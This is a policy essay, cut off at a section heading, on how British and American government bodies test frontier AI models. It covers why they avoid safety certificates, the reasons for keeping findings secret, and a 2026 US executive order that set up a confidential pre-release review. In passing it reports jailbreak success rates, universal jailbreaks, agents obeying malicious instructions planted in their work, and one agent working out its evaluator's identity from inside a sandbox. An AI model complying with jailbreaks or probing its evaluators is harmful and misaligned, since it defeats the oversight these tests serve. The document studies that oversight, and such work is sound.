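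Companies already mention government testing when they launch models. When Anthropic announced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that AISI had tested the model before release. In October it announced an upgraded version, reported the joint British and American test, and added its own conclusion that its existing level of safeguards remained appropriate. Both statements were accurate, but the institutes did not publish their report until November. For about four weeks the public could learn that two governments had tested the model but could not read the results or the disclaimer on the report's first page.

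In the House of Lords on 16 June 2026, a government minister similarly offered the fact of testing as reassurance, without saying what the tests had found. Responding to concerns about AI and national security, the minister said that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that this access had served to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, AISI did not get access to the next version of Mythos.

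Even good work by an evaluator can mislead readers into thinking that a model has no vulnerabilities left. CEPA reported that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. But AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so others may well have remained.

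These examples support AISI's caution, but they also weaken the case for refusing every kind of certificate. AISI issues no certificates, yet people are still reassured by the phrase "tested by AISI", which doesn't specify what the tests covered. A certificate that named the version, the date and the threat might mislead fewer people. The false-assurance argument is therefore much stronger against a general declaration that a model is safe than against a narrow one.

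### Warnings about DeepSeek and Mythos

Government evaluators are much less reluctant to publish bad news. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

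A year earlier, AISI had got the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 97.8% of one set of harmful requests within five attempts. The two tests used different requests and attacks, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But the institutes warned against drawing conclusions from the Claude results about whether the model was safe, while the Commerce Secretary treated the DeepSeek results as proof of danger.

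An evaluator can warn about one model and refuse to endorse any without contradicting itself, because danger is easier to establish than safety. But the DeepSeek report undermines the idea that these bodies only measure and leave every judgement to others. CAISI chose which country's models to examine, which American models to compare them with and which political claims to count, and a member of the cabinet drew the conclusion.

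CAISI also risked little by criticising DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download them, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation and could not lose access. An evaluator that depends on a company for its next test has a reason to be gentler with that company. This is also an inference, and AISI's record is some evidence against it. AISI published detailed accounts of misconduct by Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, although it needs both developers' goodwill.

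British ministers have also used AISI's results as a warning. In April 2026 the *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* told companies that AISI had found Anthropic's first Mythos model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It also said that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, where previously they had doubled every eight. The letter was meant to make businesses strengthen their defences. If AISI had overestimated Mythos, companies would have spent money on security that many of them needed anyway, whereas a mistaken certificate would have encouraged them to spend less.

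### The case for supplying the powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, accepts much of this account of AISI's limits but draws the opposite conclusion. *Safety first?* (2024) argued that evaluations cannot protect the public while companies control access to their models and nobody can act on a bad result. The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI and existing regulators a legal right to examine models and the power to keep unsafe products off the market. *Safe before sale* (2023) had already proposed borrowing from the FDA's drug approval system. A drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell its product, and the institute argued that AI developers should bear a similar burden.

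The institute criticises the government's approach, not the quality of AISI's work, which it called "world-leading", according to CEPA. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords quoted the institute's verdict that this approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a national survey that the institute published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 88% of respondents thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

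When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It gave much the same answer in April 2026 to a question about compulsory safety assessments for systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister described AISI's role as building evidence to inform the government's decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

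Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a model that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, because an employer or a hospital is accountable for it. It does little about a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack a company, since no regulator supervises the criminal's use. The question in April was about such models, and the answer did not address this problem.

A better objection is that evaluators should not also be enforcers. Companies might share less with AISI if it could use what it learned to block their products, and AISI might find it harder to admit that its tests had missed something. The Commons committee's proposal for a separate regulator largely meets this objection. The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, while AISI supplied the evidence. Australia announced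 a similar division of labour in November 2026, with penalties for companies that do not comply, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). However, some companies may still become less open if they know that AISI's evidence will go to a regulator.

British law would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if Britain ordered a developer to hand over a model and the White House asked it not to, the developer might leave the British market for a while. British businesses would then lose access to the model, while foreign attackers could still use it against them. Developers would have more reason to comply if several large markets imposed the same condition.

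A regulator with new powers would also need criteria for when to use them. The US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June after learning of a jailbreak, but a rule banning every model with a jailbreak would have banned every system AISI has tested. The committee put missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk first on its list of gaps, ahead of the power to demand a model. A regulator could reasonably stop a release on strong evidence of danger long before anyone agreed on what would prove a model safe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is most persuasive for the power to stop releases in such cases.

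## Why evaluators keep methods and findings back

Even a certifier with full legal powers would have to decide how much of its evidence to publish. AISI has kept part of its work secret from the start. In February 2024, it wrote that the details of its methods were confidential, to prevent manipulation, and that it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. AISI has not said that it declines to certify models for these reasons. Secrecy still matters to certification, because people who rely on a certificate cannot check it if the evidence is secret.

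### Four reasons for secrecy

Tests lose their value when developers can train models on them. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a question that an evaluator publishes may end up in the next model's training data, along with its answer. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 questions without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random 20. It could already solve about 8 of those 20, so memorisation adds about 12 correct answers and raises its score from 40% to about 52%.

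In its May update, AISI (2024) gave five models 95 public hacking puzzles written for students and ten that experts had written for AISI's private use. The models did about as well on the private puzzles, which suggests they had not simply memorised solutions to the public ones. An evaluator can run this check only while some of its puzzles stay private.

Developers could also game a test on purpose. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in May 2024 that it is easy to train a model on the evaluation data or to choose evaluations that suit the model. Memorised answers to a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look more dangerous, so they would not help a company get a safety certificate. But a company could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a published safeguard test, and the model could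 pass while still answering the same requests when they are reworded.

Evaluators usually have to send private test questions to a model running on the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. AISI therefore considers it important that developers guarantee not to log the questions. It also wants to tell developers enough to fix a problem without revealing its full method.

Findings can be dangerous as well. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Three of the forms he described are relevant to AI tests:

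- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an AI test, the exact wording of a working jailbreak would be one.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or simply from learning that something is possible. A criminal who had never thought of using AI for a certain kind of attack might try it after reading that a model had managed one.
- An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Attackers have countless ways to do harm and must search for a good one, and a ranking of the tasks on which AI helps most would shorten the search.

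Bostrom did not weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, so his definition covers many things that an evaluator should probably publish anyway. The AI Security Institute does publish some of them. In February 2026, it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But it withheld the details of high-risk tasks from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* "to prevent misuse".

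Evaluators withhold some information because it belongs to the companies. A company that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model also reveals when it may be released, what it can do and how its safeguards work, which competitors would like to know. American testers hold such information too. Rozen and Godoy reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had given CAISI access to unreleased models as well as public ones. Much of this information stops being secret when the model is released, though details of the safeguards can remain useful to attackers for longer.

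The last reason is national security. AISI wrote that detailed risk models often require "highly sensitive information" about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a group has the money and equipment for an attack but lacks one skill. A model that supplies that skill would be much more dangerous than its score suggests, but the agency could not explain why without revealing what it knows about the group.

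A certifier needs risk models to turn a test score into a judgement of safety. Those models would be the most secret part of its case, and also the part where it most needed to persuade people. Unlike a company's launch plans, they may have to stay secret for years.

### One finding, several audiences

Suppose AISI's testers find a jailbreak that gets an unreleased model to correct a novice's mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. Different people need to know different parts of that finding.

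To strengthen its safeguards, a developer needs the jailbreak and a few examples of the model's responses, but not the full set of questions, which AISI will want to reuse. AISI usually shares a lot with developers, and in May 2024 it sent each one detailed findings about its own model.

Findings that involve national security are harder to share, even with the developer. The engineers who can fix the model may not have security clearance. In October 2024, AISI was still working out how to disclose such findings.

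Other parts of government need to know why the finding matters. Officials who work on biological threats would want to hear that one obstacle to an attack had become smaller, but they could do their jobs without knowing the jailbreak or perhaps even the model's name. Some of them may already know, because AISI works with government experts on its most sensitive tests.

Allied institutes need enough detail to repeat the test or to look for the same weakness in other models. AISI has agreements to test models jointly with the American institute and to share research findings with the Australian one. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Sharing is simpler for a model that anyone can already download, because disclosure can't disrupt its launch. The company behind an unreleased model may have agreed to let only one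 government see it, and every additional recipient could leak the finding.

The public would probably learn the least. AISI might say nothing, or it might say that the model's safeguards had a weakness in biology and that the developer had since improved them.

Not everyone inside AISI sees the finding either. AISI described these rules in October 2024:

- Staff belong to groups with different levels of access, depending on their role. Each group has a named list of members.
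- Access is on a "need-to-know" basis, so people see sensitive material only when their work requires it.
- Each main AI company has a code name, and so does each pre-deployment test. Staff use these names when they communicate about a test, so a misdirected email need not reveal which company is about to release a model.
- Security specialists regularly try to break into AISI's systems to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

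AISI has to protect models as well as documents, because its testers remove safeguards and sometimes train a model further, which may leave them with a riskier system than the one the company supplied. The model under test can also pick up information it should not have. Code names offer little protection against an agent like OpenClaw, which worked out AISI's name from inside a sandbox.

### What AISI has named and left out

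AISI's choices about what to publish have changed over time. In May 2024, it gave the five models it tested the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and reported safeguard results for all but Yellow. Without any jailbreak, Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions. When AISI used its own attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Readers could see that safeguards were weak across the industry, but a business choosing a model could not tell which one was Green.

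Computer Weekly reported that AISI declined to say which companies' models it had tested. AISI's *Fourth progress report* states that the models were already public, so the need to protect unreleased products cannot explain this. AISI may have wanted to keep the companies' goodwill, or to avoid telling attackers which model would answer them most readily. Both explanations are guesses, since the May update said only that the models were anonymised.

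Six months later, the joint report named Claude 3.5 Sonnet but left out the British findings on biology. US AISI and UK AISI wrote only that the British institute was not publishing them "at this time", and gave no reason. The American biology results were fairly unremarkable, but nobody outside the institutes could tell whether the British results were similar.

AISI did publish biology results in December 2025, but without naming the models. The AI Security Institute explained that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was meant to show general trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Some of the trends were striking:

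- In early 2024, models beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions for the first time.
- In mid-2024, it saw the first model that was better than human experts at solving problems with experiments.
- In late 2024, models began to produce workable instructions for some of the laboratory procedures in its tests.

The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same period, late 2024. It may have been one of the models that produced workable instructions, but readers cannot tell because AISI's report does not name them.

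AISI has been much more willing to name models in other fields. In November 2025 it published insights from testing three named Claude models, one of them a pre-release version, for misaligned behaviour. In 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra in its posts, mostly in reports on cyber-attacks. As of 26 October, no title or summary on AISI's list of posts had announced biology results for a named general-purpose model. The two biology posts published that day were about specialised tools. One examined whether filtering training data makes open-weight protein models safer, and the other examined whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools.

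AISI has not explained this difference, but a plausible reason is that defenders can do more with findings about hacking. A company that reads about a model's hacking skills can update its software and check its backups within days. A hospital that learned which chatbot was best at helping with a biological virus could do very little, while a would-be attacker would know which one to use.

### What a missing certificate would reveal

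Certification would make it harder for evaluators to withhold selected findings. If AISI certified every model it found safe and said nothing about the others, people who knew the rule could guess that an uncertified model had failed. AISI would then have revealed that the finding it was trying to protect existed. Neither AISI nor CAISI has given this as a reason for refusing to certify models. It is an inference that draws on the economics of voluntary disclosure.

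In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst quality that fits what he has said, his best choice is to tell them everything.

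*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold information about a product but cannot falsify it. Customers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable. This result depends on communication costing nothing and on customers being able to detect when he is withholding something.

Grossman's buyers also know that the seller knows what is in the box. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines what happens when the audience is unsure whether the speaker knows anything. Full truth-telling is then no longer an equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently, because the audience can't tell whether a silent speaker is hiding bad news or has no news.

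Grossman's argument applies to AI by analogy. His seller discloses more to avoid suspicion, but an evaluator has nothing to sell and may not do the same. Readers can still draw the same conclusion from its silence if they know that it certifies only safe models. How confident they can be depends on how often safe models lack a certificate for another reason, such as the evaluator having no time to test them or the company refusing.

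Let d be the share of models that would fail the evaluator's tests, and c the share of the safe models that have no certificate. If the evaluator never certifies a dangerous model, the chance that an uncertified model is dangerous is

d / (d + (1 − d) × c)

The table uses an invented figure of one dangerous model in ten (d = 0.1).

| Safe models without a certificate (c) | Chance that an uncertified model is dangerous |
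|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 10% |

The last row describes the present arrangement. No model has a certificate, so an attacker learns nothing from the lack of one. A mandatory scheme would approach the first row if it tested every model promptly. An attacker would learn more from a missing certificate as the scheme covered more of the market.

Certificates for individual risks would reveal even more. If a model had certificates for cyber-attacks and chemistry but none for biology, attackers would know to look for weaknesses in biology. They could also learn from a withdrawn certificate that an evaluator had just found a serious problem, possibly before the developer had fixed it.

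Test results have been missing for several reasons. In May 2024 AISI reported no results for Green on its longest tasks, which could take a person up to 20 hours. AISI had focused some of its tests on the most capable models, and Green had completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks, so the missing results were not a sign that Green was alarmingly good at the long ones. There was no British result for Mythos 5.1 at its launch because AISI had not received the model, apparently at the request of the White House.

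The unpublished biology findings are a better test of the theory, because readers knew that AISI had results and was withholding them. Milgrom's reasoning implies that readers should have assumed the findings were bad, but only if disclosure had no downside. Publishing could have revealed AISI's private questions or helped an attacker, so AISI might have withheld ordinary findings too. The published evidence does not show whether the results were alarming.

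Attackers would also learn less from a missing certificate than the argument implies. AISI has already announced that it found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, so attackers would not be surprised that one more model had a weakness, and they would still have to find the jailbreak themselves. The argument is strongest in fields such as biology, where just revealing that a particular model is useful to an attacker can be harmful. In those fields it is a good reason not to issue public certificates while staying silent about failures, but it does little to justify refusing certificates everywhere.

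Aviation regulators rarely have this problem. If an airliner fails certification, very few people could use that knowledge to hurt anyone.

### The cost of secret evidence

An evaluator could issue certificates and keep all the evidence secret, but outsiders could then judge only the evaluator's reputation. They could not check whether the tests were relevant, whether there were enough of them or whether the scoring was accurate.

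AISI's May 2024 results show how useful such details are. AISI used a language model to grade the answers to more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, and compared its grades with those of human experts. Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked an answer as correct when people had judged it incorrect. It was less reliable in deciding which answers were partly correct. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.52 between the grader and the experts, compared with 0.8 among the experts themselves. These details let readers see that the share of fully correct answers was more trustworthy than the share of partly correct ones, which they could not have learned from a verdict of "safe" alone.

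Secrecy would also make it harder to learn from mistakes. After the 737 MAX crashes, an international panel could examine the certification documents and publish what had gone wrong. If a certified AI model caused a disaster and the evidence stayed secret, the public could not tell whether the evaluator had done poor work or had done all it reasonably could.

### Partial remedies

Under established practice in software security, a researcher who discovers a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, gives the company time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. Customers are safer because attackers do not hear about the flaw first, and the deadline discourages the company from ignoring the report. AISI has explored this approach with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it published a post on adapting it to AI safeguards.

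Telling developers about a flaw before publishing it suits jailbreaks fairly well. AISI already reports its findings to developers first, and a developer that has blocked a jailbreak has less to fear from its publication. But the same jailbreak may work on another company's model, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model already downloaded. An evaluator might have to warn many companies before publishing, including some that do not cooperate with it.

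Publishing findings after a fixed delay works much less well for dangerous abilities. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can add filters to block the answers, but those answers would still be dangerous to publish after 90 days or even ten years.

Redacted summaries avoid some of this danger. An evaluator could name the model and give the number of tasks, their general type, the human scores for comparison and any known faults in the grading, while keeping the tasks secret. Readers could then notice a small sample or a weak comparison, but not a badly written question. AISI's trends report includes much of this information but does not name the models, so it could not support a certificate for a particular model.

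Delayed publication works best for company secrets, many of which are no longer secret once a model launches. Even a short delay, like the four-week wait for the joint report, is a greater problem for customers, who have to decide whether to use a model while it is new. AISI published its biology trends 13 months after the joint report, by which time it had already tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Evidence published that late can help researchers judge whether an evaluator's past work was sound, but it is little use to someone relying on a current certificate.

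Outside reviewers with security clearance could examine everything, including the risk models, and tell the public whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May 2024, AISI said it was building an external panel to review its future publications, in addition to checks by its own research directors and government experts. Reviewers of a certificate would also need to read what AISI had decided not to publish. The public would still have to trust them without hearing their full reasons, so it would matter a great deal who chose them and whether they could publicly disagree.

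An allied institute could do part of this job. In the joint test, the British and American institutes could have compared their biology results in private and published one sentence on whether the results matched. Readers would have learned a good deal without seeing any test questions, but the institutes' official summary doesn't include such a sentence. The institutes would also have needed to commit to publishing it whatever the answer, because if they published it only when the results matched, readers would soon take its absence as a sign of disagreement.

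## How US testing became secret in 2026

In 2024 US AISI published its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the autumn of 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing, and the US government was reviewing new models under rules it would not release. Most of the change happened between June and August.

### CAISI in the spring of 2026

In April a former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times.

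His successor, Chris Fall, was new to the job when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before and after release. Developers could supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

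CAISI had agreements with five major developers but had made little commitment to the public. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI had published its reports largely by choice, so it could easily stop.

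### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He had called off the first signing in May because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

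Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave agencies 60 days to build a test of cyber ability and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that do well on it.

The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the test. The NSA is a Defense Department intelligence agency that specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA is a civilian cyber-defence agency. The three must consult several other officials, including the director of NIST. Tom's Hardware listed NIST as one of the builders, but the order gives it only this consulting role and does not mention CAISI, NIST's specialist unit for testing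 AI.

The order classifies the benchmarking process. Under the order, the agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

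The voluntary framework has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

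In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public could wait much longer, because the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have the model to themselves.

A developer can decline every step. Section 3 also bars the use of its provisions to create a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance requirement. This limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. For example, the Commerce Department can still restrict a model under export law.

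### What "covered frontier model" means

The label marks a level of cyber ability and is not a finding that a model is safe or unsafe. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking. Safeguards don't affect the label either, so a model that was very good at hacking would be above the threshold even with excellent safeguards, and a mediocre one would be below it even with none.

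Defenders can use the same skills as attackers, so the label is not only a warning. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

A safety certificate needs a threshold for acceptable risk, but the order's threshold only identifies which models the government wants to examine. Section 3 sets no pass mark and does not require any official to declare a model fit for release.

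Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* suggested that the benchmark could mark a move away from the federal government's earlier thresholds, which were based on computing power. Measuring a model's ability is more informative than measuring computing power, but a test with a small token budget or poor scaffolding could leave a dangerous model below the threshold. Outside researchers cannot check a classified test for such mistakes.

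### The order to stop publishing

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. They had also told it to remove the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally.

Both instructions are known only from unnamed people familiar with the matter. In a statement carried by Hindustan Times, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instructions, but praised Cairncross and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

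The unnamed sources also described a struggle over who should control the tests. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and complained that the order assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI publicly sided with CAISI and called for giving it more resources and responsibilities.

The evidence that reports stopped is stronger than the evidence that an instruction caused this. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. There was at least one exception, the joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published in July.

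### A finished framework that nobody published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The order had not classified the framework, and many observers expected to read it. According to Axios, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

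Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the document with officials in Washington the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, cited unnamed sources for the list of companies and wrote that it was unclear whether the text was final. The government has since dated the document 31 July, which supports the official's claim that it was ready on time.

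In September the framework was still secret. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part.

### The lawsuit

According to its *Complaint* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked for the names of the participants, the terms of their participation, the legal authority for the review and the criteria for early access to models. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of its limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

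The White House's science office soon released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, described them in a blog post, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He learned little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on a little-known site that covers AI incidents and lawsuits, summarised the government's letter and its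 index of the records:

| Records | Pages | Description | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged communications |
| 1 | 7 | Draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | Privileged communications |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, from 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

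The letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a ground that applies only to properly classified information. But in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

The government also cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the review, so the public cannot read its explanation of which law allows the programme. A scheme that restricts who can use a model needs more legal authority than a purely voluntary one, which may need little.

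As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds. The latest sign of the administration's plans is a 3 December meeting between its AI task force and companies about a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but no plan to publish the framework.

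### CAISI's position by November

By early November, CAISI no longer had a permanent director. Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. The centre's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics cited in the ABC News version of the story feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

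The request might only change who attends a meeting, or it might let political staff decide which results reach other agencies. CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if political staff did this.

### Could a secret review work as an unofficial licence?

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products". Marcus similarly described the framework as a way to evaluate which frontier models can be released. If they are right, companies need permission under a standard the public has never seen.

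The order's text doesn't support this, because it lets companies refuse the review without penalty. But lawyers have questioned how free the choice is. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggested that participation might be close to "de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that refused would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework in its title as voluntary "with mandatory implications".

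Companies had recently seen that scrutiny could lead to a shutdown. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Protect Democracy says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that nobody had previously used this legal authority to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first for a limited group of "trusted partners" designated by the government, and the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

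The framework cannot have caused this suspension, because it was not finished until the end of July. But the suspension showed that the government could stop a model under a separate power that Section 3's ban on licensing does not affect. A company might therefore submit its next model to avoid another unexpected suspension.

How much pressure this creates depends partly on the delay. Suppose a review would postpone a launch by five days, because most of it could run alongside the company's own tests. If refusing carried a chance p of an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's, the company would expect to lose fewer days by taking part whenever

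18p > 5

so p would have to exceed about 28%. If the review postponed the launch by the full 30 days, the company would lose fewer days by refusing, even if an 18-day suspension were certain. These figures leave out the damage to customers who already rely on a model when it goes offline, which could make a much smaller risk worth avoiding.

Companies have spoken favorably about taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". He also expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. These statements show that some companies cooperate, but they are weak evidence that companies do so without pressure, because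 a company that needs the government's goodwill has little reason to complain in public.

The evidence of government control is stronger for early access than for public release. In the 28 withheld emails and letters, the government told companies which partners could have a model before its release. The first of these messages dates from five weeks before the framework. The government says the partners' names came from customer lists it received in confidence, which suggests that companies proposed at least some of the partners and officials approved them.

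Protect Democracy also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The group makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but does not assert direct knowledge. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, but that does not prove that OpenAI needed permission.

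None of these accounts identifies a model that the government blocked through the framework. A block might never become public, since neither side has to report the review and the company could announce a delay instead. Anthropic's apparent decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from British testers at the White House's request also suggests that officials can get what they want without a formal order. The review probably gives the government considerable influence, but there is too little evidence to say that it decides which models reach the public.

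Even if it did, a model's release would not amount to a safety certificate, because a customer could not tell whether the model had passed a demanding review, fallen below the cyber threshold or never entered the process.

### The case for classification

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticises the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps test questions out of models' training data. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that national security tests could contain classified information.

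Companies benefit from confidentiality too. Jenner & Block considers the order's protections critical for developers that want to stop a submitted model from spreading further. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. If developers thought the government would leak or publish such details, fewer would volunteer for review.

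The argument also partly applies to the list of trusted partners, which could reveal companies' customers and show spies where to look for a powerful model that is not yet on sale. Publishing the number of partners, or the kinds of organisations that qualify, would be much less risky.

Classifying the entire framework is harder to justify. According to Axios, the framework should set out the confidentiality and security rules that apply when the government has a model. Some of those rules could help an intruder. But the government could tell the public how a company enters the review, how long the review lasts and whether the company can appeal, without revealing how officials protect the model. The government maintains that it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

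### The case on accountability

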